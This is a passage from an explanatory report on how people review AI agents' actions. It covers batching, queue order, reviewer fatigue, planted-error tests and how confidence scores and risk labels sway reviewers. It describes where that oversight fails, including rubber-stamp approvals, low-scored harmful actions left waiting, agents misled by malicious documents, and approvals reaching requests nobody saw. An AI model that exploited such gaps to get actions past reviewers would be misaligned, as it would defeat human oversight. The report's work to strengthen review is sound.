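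Grouping also makes agents wait. Suppose the 109 flagged actions arrive evenly over an eight-hour day and the reviewer handles them in four sessions, one every two hours. Each session would contain about 27 actions and take 55 minutes. Actions would wait almost an hour and a half on average before review began, compared with less than two minutes if the reviewer took each one as it came. Hourly sessions would reduce the average wait to about 43 minutes.

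That delay is acceptable for finished work and for many logged actions, if any harm will not spread in the meantime. It is also acceptable when the agent can save its state and work on something else. It makes little sense when a developer is waiting for the result, where sending fewer requests is a better remedy. A team can also let only urgent, high-risk actions interrupt the reviewer and batch the rest.

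Requests that wait can also become outdated. By the time a reviewer approves an update to a customer's record, someone else may have changed the record. The software should therefore check whether the situation has changed since the reviewer saw it, and ask again if it has. If a user stops the agent, the software should withdraw every open request so that a late approval cannot restart part of the work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, treats this last rule as a basic requirement.

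### Approving many actions with one click

No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when people approve a list of separate agent actions with one click. The closest comparison is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where some participants wrote rules in advance that could decide many actions at once. In the initial randomised sample of 94 people, these rules and the remaining prompts together blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking about each action did (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points). This is a reason for caution about broad decisions, but it doesn't measure list approval, because a list shows people each action before they click, while a rule covers actions that nobody has seen yet.

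Deciding on a whole list with one click is least suitable in the filtered queue, where 8% of actions are harmful. A list of ten there has a more than one in two chance of containing at least one harmful action, so a reviewer with perfect judgment would have to refuse most lists, along with many acceptable actions. In the unfiltered queue, where 0.2% of actions are harmful, the chance is only 2%. Lists are easier to justify there, but reviewers would soon learn to expect nothing wrong, and one careless click would then approve ten actions.

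If a team wants lists, it could restrict them to similar, reversible, low-risk actions, such as formatting changes to 30 files. The reviewer should be able to remove one item without refusing the others. The software must also apply the reviewer's click only to the actions on the screen. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a design with a single slot for the current request, in which an answer can reach a request the person never saw. Giving every request its own identifier prevents this, and would also stop an agent from adding an action to a list while someone is reading it.

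### Setting a batch size and adjusting it

A team can start by deciding what counts as one item and timing careful reviews of a few dozen. The mammography results do not translate directly into a number of commands, because it is unclear whether people tire with the number of decisions or with the hours worked. Reading 200 mammograms takes about two hours, which is enough time for only 60 two-minute reviews. When each item takes longer to review than a mammogram, it is more cautious to limit sessions by time than by number of items.

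For dedicated reviewers, an hour is a reasonable first session length. It is long enough to reveal the decline that laboratory studies find after 30 minutes, and no longer than sessions that mammogram readers and airport screeners have handled well. At two minutes per item, reviewers would get through 30 items in an hour, so the 133 daily items would need four or five sessions. Developers who answer prompts during other work need a different limit. The planted-command experiment is a reason to keep them well below 50 prompts per session, but it cannot identify a safe number.

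The next step is to plant errors at random positions and compare each reviewer's catch rate in the first half hour with their rate in the second. Comparing people with themselves avoids the main weakness of the 17% and 5% figures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%, a team needs about 346 planted errors, split evenly between the two half hours. That takes three weeks at 24 a day but more than eight months at two a day, so a small team may have to combine results from several reviewers or accept that it can detect only a very large fall.

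The team also needs false alarm rates, which it can estimate by having a second person examine the actions that reviewers stopped. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of planted errors in the first half hour, with a 6% false alarm rate, and 45% in the second half hour. If the false alarm rate has dropped to 2.7%, d′ is still 1.8 and only the reviewer's threshold for stopping an action has changed. If the rate is still 6%, d′ has fallen to 1.4, which means the reviewer has become worse at telling errors from correct actions.

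| Change in the second half hour | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate steady, false alarms steady or lower | No harmful decline | Runs of 90 minutes |
| Both rates lower, d′ steady | Higher threshold | An earlier break, or more planted errors |
| Catch rate lower, false alarms steady or higher | Poorer discrimination | Runs of 30 minutes, rotation, or more time per item |

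The team should repeat the comparison after each change, because a break that helps one group may do nothing for another. It should also record how many items each reviewer has already handled that day, since a short break may not undo the effect of a long morning. If planted errors are making reviewers more alert, the chosen session length will be safe only while the team keeps planting them.

Between tests with planted errors, software can monitor other signs of careless review, but they are easy to misread. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, fewer disagreements with the agent, and reviewers who stop asking for more information. Speed alone does not prove carelessness, since English mammogram readers became a quarter faster over 200 cases with no detectable loss of sensitivity. A slow response may also just mean that the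 work was waiting in a queue. That is probably what happened in the data from Yu and colleagues, where the time before a review arrived rose 3.5-fold while comments on individual lines fell. These signs are best used to decide when to run another test.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their own measurements. A reviewer who knows that their manager penalises fast approvals can leave each prompt open for two minutes without reading it. Managers should therefore use the results to set workloads and breaks, not to rate individual performance.

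## Choosing the order of the queue

The order in which a reviewer takes the items in a queue determines how long each one waits, and it can also change how the reviewer judges an item.

### How ranking changes the wait

Many queues are first in, first out, so the reviewer always takes the item that has waited longest. This rule is easy to explain and prevents any item from being postponed indefinitely, but a request to restore a crashed website has to wait behind every formatting change that arrived earlier. Ranking by urgency lets the reviewer handle the website first. If all reviews take about the same time, though, ranking can't shorten the average wait, because any time saved for urgent items is added to the wait for others.

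Putting urgent items first helps most when the reviewer is busy. In the simple queueing model used earlier, items wait an average of 38 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time. If the most urgent tenth of items always go next, they wait about 2 minutes and the others wait 42. But the reviewer of 109 flagged actions is busy only 45% of the day and rarely has a backlog, so ranking would shorten the wait for urgent actions by less than a minute. Ranking matters more if that reviewer collects the actions into sessions of 27, because the last action in a session then starts 52 minutes after the first.

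An urgent item could also interrupt a review. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) models both radiologists who switch immediately and radiologists who finish the current case first. If reviews take two minutes, switching immediately would get the urgent item reviewed less than two minutes sooner, and the reviewer would have to return to a half-read item. Interruption makes more sense when a review takes half an hour.

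Hospital data also suggest that ranking helps mainly when there is a backlog. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, 2025) studied software that moves chest scans to the front of the queue if they may show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. After the hospital introduced the software, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 69 minutes to 47 during working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell only from 45 minutes to 42, which could be chance. Scans of all kinds arrived more often during working hours, every 2.2 minutes on average, compared with every 3.2 minutes at other times.

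This was a before-and-after comparison from 2018 to 2022, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The researchers also excluded about a third of the scans because staff had recorded completion times later than the report times. However, a queueing model that used the hospital's arrival and reading times predicted savings of 30 minutes in working hours and 2 minutes outside them. The observed savings were close to both predictions, which makes it more likely that the new order caused them.

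### Reordering compared with alerts

Moving urgent items up the queue seems to achieve much more than only sending an alert about them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies of AI triage. Systems that reordered the radiologists' list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for systems that only sent a notification.

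Those figures compare different hospitals with different backlogs, so other causes may explain part of the gap. But Health Imaging's *AI tells radiologists which CTs to read next* reports the same pattern at a single medical centre in Dallas. Pop-up alerts about possible bleeding in the brain had no effect on waiting times there, while reordering the list shortened them. This may be because a radiologist who gets an alert still has to stop, find the scan and decide whether to read it now. Similarly, a warning about a dangerous agent action may not get it reviewed much sooner if the action stays 40th in the queue.

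A chest X-ray study published in August 2026 found far larger time savings, but ranking cannot explain most of them. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) asked eight radiologists in Singapore to report 1,054 X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week gap, they reported the same X-rays from a list that AI had sorted into four levels of urgency. Average turnaround fell from 876 minutes to 82.

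In the second round, software also helped write the reports, which cut the median time per report from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Turnaround fell by about 90% even for normal X-rays, which ranking alone should have delayed. The radiologists had also worked from live lists in the first round and a saved set in the second. Turnaround was measured from the start of a reporting session, not from the patient's scan, so the figures do not show how long patients waited.

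Comparing X-rays within the same round better isolates the effect of the order. In arrival order, median turnaround did not differ reliably between levels of urgency. With the ranked list, it was 19 minutes for critical X-rays, 64 for normal ones and 56 overall. If critical X-rays would otherwise have taken about the overall median, ranking cut their turnaround by about 37 minutes. The estimate is rough because only 28 X-rays were critical.

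### Urgent items that the software ranks low

Ranking speeds up an item only if the software recognises it as urgent. *Advanced machine learning in action* describes an algorithm that in 2017 searched 347 routine head scans for bleeding and moved 94 of them to the urgent list. Radiologists found bleeding in 60 of those. They read the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes and the routine ones after 512 minutes.

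The algorithm detected 70% of the scans with bleeding, so about 26 patients with bleeding stayed on the routine list. Doctors had already ordered these scans as routine, so the algorithm added only the time that radiologists spent on the scans that jumped ahead. The 19-minute figure covers only the patients whose bleeding the algorithm found, and the average for all patients with bleeding would be much longer.

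*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effect of such misses by simulating about a million X-rays at a Hamburg hospital. AI checked each X-ray for eight findings and ranked it by the most urgent one detected. Pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung, ranked highest. The table shows turnaround times in minutes.

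| Order of the list | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 80 | 890 | 80 |
| AI ranking | 36 | 1,178 | 114 |
| AI ranking set to miss fewer findings | 37 | 1,293 | 102 |
| AI ranking with a maximum wait | 39 | 979 | 114 |
| Ranking without any mistakes | 30 | 320 | 132 |

At its main setting, the AI missed 18% of the pneumothoraces. If it detected nothing else on such an X-ray, the patient went to the end of the list and stayed behind urgent cases that arrived later. Lowering the share of misses to 5% did not help, probably because false alarms rose from 5% to 20% and filled the front of the list. The longest turnaround is a single case among tens of thousands, so small differences in that column mean little, but it was longer than under arrival order for all eight findings.

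The maximum wait was more useful. Once an X-ray had waited for a set time, it moved to the front regardless of rank. This added about three minutes to the average turnaround for pneumothorax but cut the longest turnaround by 200 minutes. Baltruschat and colleagues warn against making the limit too short, because nearly every X-ray would then become overdue and rank equally.

Some urgent cases rank low because nobody has built a tool to look for them. Mastrianni and colleagues model a hospital that has software for some causes of stroke but not others. Every scan the software flags, including false alarms, goes ahead of a patient whose condition it does not cover. That patient can wait substantially longer than if the hospital had no AI. If the hospital also ranks the flagged conditions by urgency, patients with the most urgent condition save more time and the remaining patients lose more.

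An agent filter can have the same gap. If it scores deletions and leaked passwords but not emails sent to the wrong customer, each new deletion pushes those emails further back in the queue. Adding a detector for a different problem would delay them further, even if the detector was accurate.

### Ranking by the harm a review would prevent

Content moderators face this problem because posts can spread while waiting for review. Meta ranks items for its moderators by predicted views, severity and review time. Predicted views matter because a harmful post does more damage if more people see it before a moderator removes it. Review time matters because one slow case can delay several quick ones. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) points out that, in queues generally, putting short jobs first reduces the average wait.

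Reddit lets its volunteer moderators order their own queues, for example by age or number of reports. Moderators can use knowledge that a score doesn't reflect, such as which discussion is about to turn hostile. But an unpleasant or complicated item may stay in the queue because everyone prefers to start with something else.

For agent actions that have already run, the equivalent of predicted views is the damage a mistake keeps doing until somebody reverses it. A paused action does no damage while it waits, so a team should rank paused actions mostly by how badly people need the results.

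For logged actions, let p be the probability that the action was harmful, H the reviewer's catch rate, r the loss for each minute that a harmful action stands, and t the review time in minutes. Then

priority = pHr / t

The numerator, pHr, is the expected harm prevented by finishing the review one minute sooner. Dividing by t gives more weight to short reviews, because they free the reviewer for the next item sooner. The table uses invented figures and a catch rate of 60%.

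| Logged action | Chance of harm | Loss per minute if harmful | Review time | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a price in an online shop | 2% | $50 | 1 minute | 0.60 |
| Gave more staff access to a folder | 5% | $40 | 4 minutes | 0.30 |
| Rewrote 40 customer records | 10% | $24 | 12 minutes | 0.12 |
| Closed a support ticket | 3% | $1 | 1 minute | 0.02 |

If the reviewer takes the actions in this order, the expected loss that instant action would have prevented is about $31. If the reviewer starts with the action most likely to be harmful and works down, that loss is about $48, because everything else waits 12 minutes behind the customer records. When losses grow steadily and the list is fixed, no order does better than ranking by priority. The formula does not suit losses that arrive all at once. If a faulty mailing is scheduled for noon, the reviewer needs to see it before then,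 whatever its score.

The estimates of p and r will often be wrong by a factor of two or more. An error that size could swap the price change and the folder, which would do little damage, but it would not put the support ticket first. A larger danger is that the software gives a harmful action a probability near zero. On a busy day, new actions could then keep moving ahead of the harmful one until the reviewer goes home.

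A maximum wait prevents this as long as the reviewer can keep up. The limit should depend on the type of action and not on its score, since it protects against wrong scores. For example, a team could allow two hours for anything that changes customer data and a day for internal notes. If 40 actions arrive every hour and the reviewer can handle only 30, most of the queue will eventually be overdue and the reviewer will be working in order of arrival again. The team then needs more reviewers or a more selective filter.

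### How position affects what reviewers find

Even when reviewers finish the whole queue on time, they may give less attention to items near the end. Code review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, so most reviewers reach them in that order. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, examined 219,476 proposed changes to 138 public Java projects and found that files shown later received fewer comments. This remained true after they accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests.

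Fewer comments could mean that later files had fewer faults, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files, two of which contained a planted defect. About half the participants saw one defective file first and the other last, and the rest saw the reverse. No participant knew about the defects in advance.

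One defect was in a discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The odds of finding it (the number who found it divided by the number who missed it) were 64% lower when the file came last.

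The other defect was a missing `break` statement, which made the program charge British customers too much for shipping. Participants found it 52% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that people easily recognise a missing `break` because it is a familiar pattern, while the discount defect required them to compare the code with its description. If so, position should matter more for agent actions that look normal until the reviewer checks them against the user's instructions.

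Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet more than 70% denied that position had affected whether they found either defect. So asking reviewers whether the order suits them is a poor way to find out whether they overlook the last items.

In the English mammography trial, by contrast, reversing the order of a batch did not change how many cancers readers found. Radiologists have to record a decision about each woman, whereas a code reviewer can approve all five files after skimming the last. This difference may matter more than the order itself, so a tool that asks for a separate decision on each file or action might reduce the effect of position, although no study has tested this for agents.

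### What 330,343 pull requests add

A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a shared program. In their September 2026 study of 330,343 pull requests, Rahman and colleagues looked for a link between a file's position and later bugs. Among files that developers changed again in a later pull request, that next change included a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in 30th position. The trend is in the same direction as in Fregnan's experiment, but position explained very little of the difference between files.

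The size of the pull request was more clearly related to reviewers' attention. Each additional file reduced the odds that any particular file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to about 60% over ten additional files. So a reviewer's comments on an agent's large change may concern only a small part of it, and the number of comments is not evidence that someone has read the rest.

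Files that received comments were also slightly more likely to need a bug fix later. Reviewers probably comment more on complicated files, which have more bugs to begin with, so this difference does not show that comments are useless. To measure the benefit of commenting, researchers would need to compare equally risky files with and without comments.

Later bug fixes are an imperfect measure of what reviewers missed. Rahman and colleagues identified fixes by words such as "bug", "fix" and "error" in developers' descriptions of their changes. A fix may repair a fault older than the reviewed change, or respond to a new requirement. The measure also misses faults that nobody noticed. The 57% figure leaves out files that nobody changed again, so it does not mean that more than half of all reviewed files contained a bug.

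The effect of position is especially hard to isolate because the files were in alphabetical order. Some kinds of file tend to appear early or late because of their names, and the analysis did not adjust for each file's complexity or how often developers changed it. Reviewers also did not have to follow the list, and in an earlier survey by the same researchers, 58% of developers said they used some other order. Reviewing in a different order would weaken any real effect of position in the data, so the small trend is compatible with the large effect in Fregnan's experiment. The experiment is better evidence that position can cause misses, and the pull requests suggest that position has a modest overall influence on everyday software.

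### How one decision affects the next

A reviewer's decision on an item can depend on the items around it as well as its position in the queue. A 2016 study by the economists Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that asylum judges and baseball umpires in the United States and loan officers in India tended to alternate their decisions more than the cases justified. Asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. The researchers could check umpires' decisions on whether a pitch was a strike against the ball's recorded path.

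The researchers favor the gambler's fallacy as the explanation, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely to come next. The effect was stronger after longer runs and when people had weaker incentives to be accurate, and weaker among experienced people. They could not completely rule out another cause, that a case looks worse after a strong one and better after a weak one.

Carry-over can also work in the opposite direction. In 2017 Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn analysed three collections of labels from online workers and found that giving one item a label sometimes made workers more likely to give the next item the same label, and sometimes less likely. They suggested showing each worker the items in a different random order, so that an item isn't influenced in the same way for every worker, although each judgment can still influence the next.

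These findings suggest that a reviewer of agent actions might refuse a harmless command after 40 approvals because a refusal feels overdue. A command that exposes a few email addresses may also seem minor after one that would have deleted a database. The size of either effect in agent review has not been established. Claude Code users approve the vast majority of permission prompts, and after a long run of approvals they may instead expect to approve the next one too, as the research on rare targets suggests. Carry-over is a good reason to show two reviewers the same actions in different orders, but it is too uncertain to justify shuffling a queue that needs urgent attention.

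### Four ways to order agent actions

A designer can sort agent actions by risk, by task or by dependency, or shuffle them. Each order makes some problems easier to see and others harder.

| Order | What it helps reviewers notice | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| By risk | Harm that is urgent and has a high score | Harmful actions with low scores, and steps that are dangerous only together |
| By task | A harmful sequence, or a departure from the user's request | Urgent actions in other tasks |
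| By dependency | Where an error began and what it affects | Which action is most urgent |
| Shuffled | Changes in a reviewer's performance over a session | Connections between actions |

Sorting by risk also makes harmful actions more common early in the queue and rarer later. Suppose it puts seven of the nine harmful actions among the first 30 of the 109 flagged ones. Then 23% of the first 30 are harmful, but only 2.5% of the other 79. The two harmful actions near the end wait longest, and by then the reviewer may be tired and has seen almost nothing wrong for some time. A team can partly correct this by placing more planted errors near the end. Putting 18 of the day's 24 among the last 79 actions would raise the share of bad items there to 21%.

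Sorting by task keeps related steps together. If an agent reads a customer file and then posts in a public channel, a reviewer who sees both steps one after the other can recognise the leak. In a queue sorted by risk, other agents' actions might come between the two steps, or the reviewer might see the post before the file. Staying with one task also saves the reviewer from repeatedly working out what an agent is trying to do. However, a series of sensible steps may make the reviewer too trusting by the time the agent does something wrong, and a long task can delay an urgent action in another task.

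Dependency order puts each action after the ones it relies on. For example, an agent might edit a settings file, write a script that reads those settings, and ask to run the script on a customer database. The request to run the script would have the highest risk score, but the reviewer cannot judge it without knowing what the script and settings contain. If the reviewer rejects the script, they also do not need to consider the request to run it.

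Many developers would like this kind of order. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers and found that only 10% thought alphabetical order was best for reviewing several files, while 66% asked for features such as grouping by dependency or a customisable order. But these preferences may not show which order works best, since Fregnan's participants were poor judges of how order affected them. It has not yet been shown that people catch more faults when they review an agent's work in dependency order.

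Shuffling is most useful for checking the reviewers. If harmful actions tend to come first, a reviewer may stop fewer actions later in the session simply because of the queue's order. If the order is random, a fall is more likely to reflect a change in the reviewer. For the same reason, a second reviewer who audits logged actions should get them in a different order from the first. Shuffling whole tasks is better than shuffling single actions, because both reviewers can still see how the steps fit together.

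A team can combine these orders. The queue can rank tasks by their most urgent waiting action, show the steps within each task in dependency order, and move any task to the front once it reaches its maximum wait. If the urgent action comes late in a long task, the reviewer should see it immediately with only the earlier steps it depends on, and return to the rest of the task afterwards.

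## Showing confidence, risk labels and recommendations

A review screen can show the software's own assessment beside an item, such as "95% safe", a red "high risk" label or a recommendation to approve. This can alert reviewers to a danger they would have overlooked, but it can also persuade them to approve an action they would otherwise have stopped.

### What a calibrated score means

A score is calibrated if its percentages match what happens. For example, 95% of the actions labelled "95% safe" should turn out to be harmless. The table shows an invented queue of 1,000 actions.

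| Label | Actions | Harmful actions if the score is calibrated | Harmful actions if the score is overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% safe | 800 | 8 | 24 |
| 95% safe | 160 | 8 | 16 |
| 80% safe | 40 | 8 | 12 |

Even when the score is calibrated, a third of the harmful actions carry the most reassuring label, because so many actions get that label.

A calibrated score can also be useless. If the software labelled all 1,000 actions "97.6% safe", the label would be perfectly calibrated, since 24 of them are harmful, but it would not help anyone find those 24. This weakness shows in the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, counting ties as half. AUC is 0.50 for the uniform label and 0.76 for the calibrated three-level score. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated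 probability and the outcome, is almost the same for both (0.023 and 0.022) because harm is so rare. A low Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a risk label is useful.

Reviewers also need to know what a percentage measures. An agent's confidence in an action is usually its estimate of how likely the action is to achieve the task. An agent may be 98% sure that a command will empty a folder, and be right, even though the user needed the files. A separate checker's risk score estimates how likely the action is to do harm or exceed the user's instructions. If a malicious document has misled the agent, the agent's confidence may stay high, but a checker that never read the document could still notice the problem.

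*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated and may mislead users. It suggests testing whether people do better with estimates based on the agent's measured consistency. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) ran a fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

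That success may not carry over to other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried several confidence measures for GPT-5-mini. On three sets of questions about deception, one of which involved sabotage by AI agents, every measure had an AUC of about 0.50 for separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. That is no better than chance, so showing reviewers a confidence percentage on those questions would not have helped them judge which answers were right.

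### How an accurate label can lower the catch rate

Suppose 1,000 actions carry the label "95% safe" and exactly 50 of them are harmful. A reviewer who reads every action and catches 60% of the harmful ones stops 30. If the reviewer trusts the label enough to read only a third of the actions and approve the rest unread, they stop 10. The catch rate falls from 60% to 20% even though the label is accurate.

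Using the earlier figures (two minutes for a review, 600 for a harmful action and 10 for a mistaken refusal), skipping two-thirds of the reading saves about 1,700 minutes, including time saved through fewer mistaken refusals. But the 20 additional harmful actions add 12,000 minutes. If the label were "99.9% safe" and equally accurate, the additional harm from the same skipping would add only about 240 minutes, so skipping would be sensible.

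The wording hides this difference because both labels sound like reasons to approve. In the earlier example, the cheapest policy was to block any action with more than about a 3% chance of harm, so a "95% safe" action, which has a 5% chance, would be blocked. A label such as "1 in 20 actions like this causes harm" gives the same information without sounding like an endorsement.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

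Suggestions can strongly influence even trained people, such as radiologists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

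Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these gaps combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez cautions that the figures may not apply directly to clinical practice because the AI was simulated. A real system would probably be wrong less than 30% of the time, but people might then trust it more and be more likely to accept its rare errors.

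In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and harms of AI separately by having ten British mammogram readers examine the same 60 cases twice. The readers first worked without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious regions and scored each from 10 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these images.

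The AI did not explicitly rule out those cancers. Readers apparently took the absence of a mark as reassurance, so an approval screen that shows only warnings may have the same effect as one that labels everything else "safe".

Readers also became less likely to raise false alarms when the AI wrongly marked healthy tissue. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI's highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A low score beside a mark may reassure people more than the mark alarms them. Both changes would also occur if readers were more reluctant to call anyone back when using AI.

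Studies differ on whether experience protects reviewers from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for bulges in blood vessels. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share among very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But in Dratsch's experiment, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

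Scores can still help on average. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers of 150 mammograms had a higher mean AUC when an AI system scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial also saw risk scores and caught more cancers. These results are compatible with Taib's because a system that is usually right can improve average performance while making its own misses harder for people to catch.

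### Changing how the score looks

Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that showing the probability of each AI output might reduce such errors. The evidence for this is weak. In *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023), ten radiologists looked for lung nodules on 140 chest X-rays. Their AUC was 0.82 without AI and 0.87 when they saw the AI's findings as text. It was 0.77 with text and a confidence score, and 0.80 with text, a confidence score and an overlay on the image. Neither of the last two results differed reliably from reading without AI.

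The results don't prove that the confidence score cancelled the benefit of the text, because the reported tests compared each display only with no AI, not with the other displays. But eight of the ten radiologists preferred the fullest display, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen one with no measurable benefit.

Marking the suspicious area has had better results elsewhere. Bernstein and Atalay found that wrong AI results increased radiologists' misses and false alarms on chest X-rays, but both kinds of error were less common when the AI outlined the region it flagged as suspicious. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, a Milan study by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, found that six radiologists followed deliberately altered AI recommendations in 36% of cases, but in only about 17% when heatmaps showed which parts of the image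 had influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the readings with heatmaps came after those without, so the radiologists may also have learned to be more careful.

For an agent's command, the equivalent would be to highlight the web address or file name that raised the risk score. The reviewer could then check that detail instead of having to decide whether to trust a percentage alone.

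Bernstein and Atalay also found fewer false alarms when the hospital would delete the AI's result than when it would keep the result in the patient's record. Perhaps overruling a warning feels risky when others may read that warning later. Reviewers could likewise refuse too many agent actions if every approval against the software's advice went into a permanent log.

A display that reviewers prefer may not improve their decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians assessed AI outlines on spinal scans. When they could see how uncertain the AI was, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. That would be an improvement if they could still recognise a faulty outline, but over-reliance (accepting a machine's output when it is wrong) could also raise trust and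 shorten reviews.

### Showing evidence, a verdict or two answers

Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, one of them without AI help, in a fact-checking experiment. Paid raters, an average of 72 per condition, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower and its verdict was right only 60% of the time.

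| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Helped | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Helped | Possibly hurt |
| Verdict and confidence | Helped | Hurt |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | Helped most | Hurt |
| Two arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

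With search results and quoted evidence, raters judged 79% of sentences correctly when the AI was right, compared with 71% without help. When the AI was wrong, they judged 64% correctly, compared with 62% without help. This was the only display that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong, and the only one that clearly improved accuracy overall. The quotations may have helped even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

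Raters who were shown confidence scores saw low ones for these sentences, along with repeated warnings that the assistant could be wrong, but they still followed its mistaken verdicts. Showing uncertainty was not enough to make them check more carefully.

In a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Showing search results and evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing reasoning, a verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were without assistance. A company that adopts a display because it helps new reviewers should therefore test it again once they have experience.

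A review screen can also show alternatives instead of a single verdict. Xu and colleagues gave people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's own. The gain was 17 percentage points where the AI's answer was right and 5 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

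So the second answer did little to help people correct the AI. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The test covered only 122 questions and the participants were not specialists, so a second answer might still be useful when the AI is wrong. For agent approval, the result suggests that listing "probably safe" first and "possible data leak" second could give the reviewer much the same impression as "probably safe" alone.

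### When people reject a correct warning

People can also give the software too little weight. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a judgment from a fictitious AI, on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true. The more confidently the AI called an account a lie, the further people's answers were from its judgment. When the AI was right 89% of the time, people who saw its judgments had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone.

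People's judgments may have been furthest from the AI's most confident accusations because they gave the AI little weight and usually believed the writer, not because its confidence put them off. The loss of accuracy is firmer evidence that they made poor use of a good signal. Reviewers may accept warnings about agents more readily, since refusing a command is socially easier than calling a person a liar. But if most of a checker's warnings turn out to be false alarms, reviewers would have a different reason to disbelieve later ones.

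The same people can rely on AI both too much and too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists were shown an AI's probabilities for various conditions on chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help.

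According to the researchers' model, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight overall, but they also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Treating related evidence as independent can also make a reviewer of agent actions underestimate risk. Suppose 10% of flagged actions are harmful, and a familiar file name is three times as common in acceptable actions as in harmful ones. A reviewer who sees a familiar name should lower their estimate of the risk to 3.6%. If the checker's reassuring score is based on the same file name and the reviewer counts it as new evidence, their estimate falls to 1.2%.

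A score is most useful when it reflects something the reviewer can't easily see, such as the origin of an attachment. The software could show the origin instead.

### Content moderation and approval prompts

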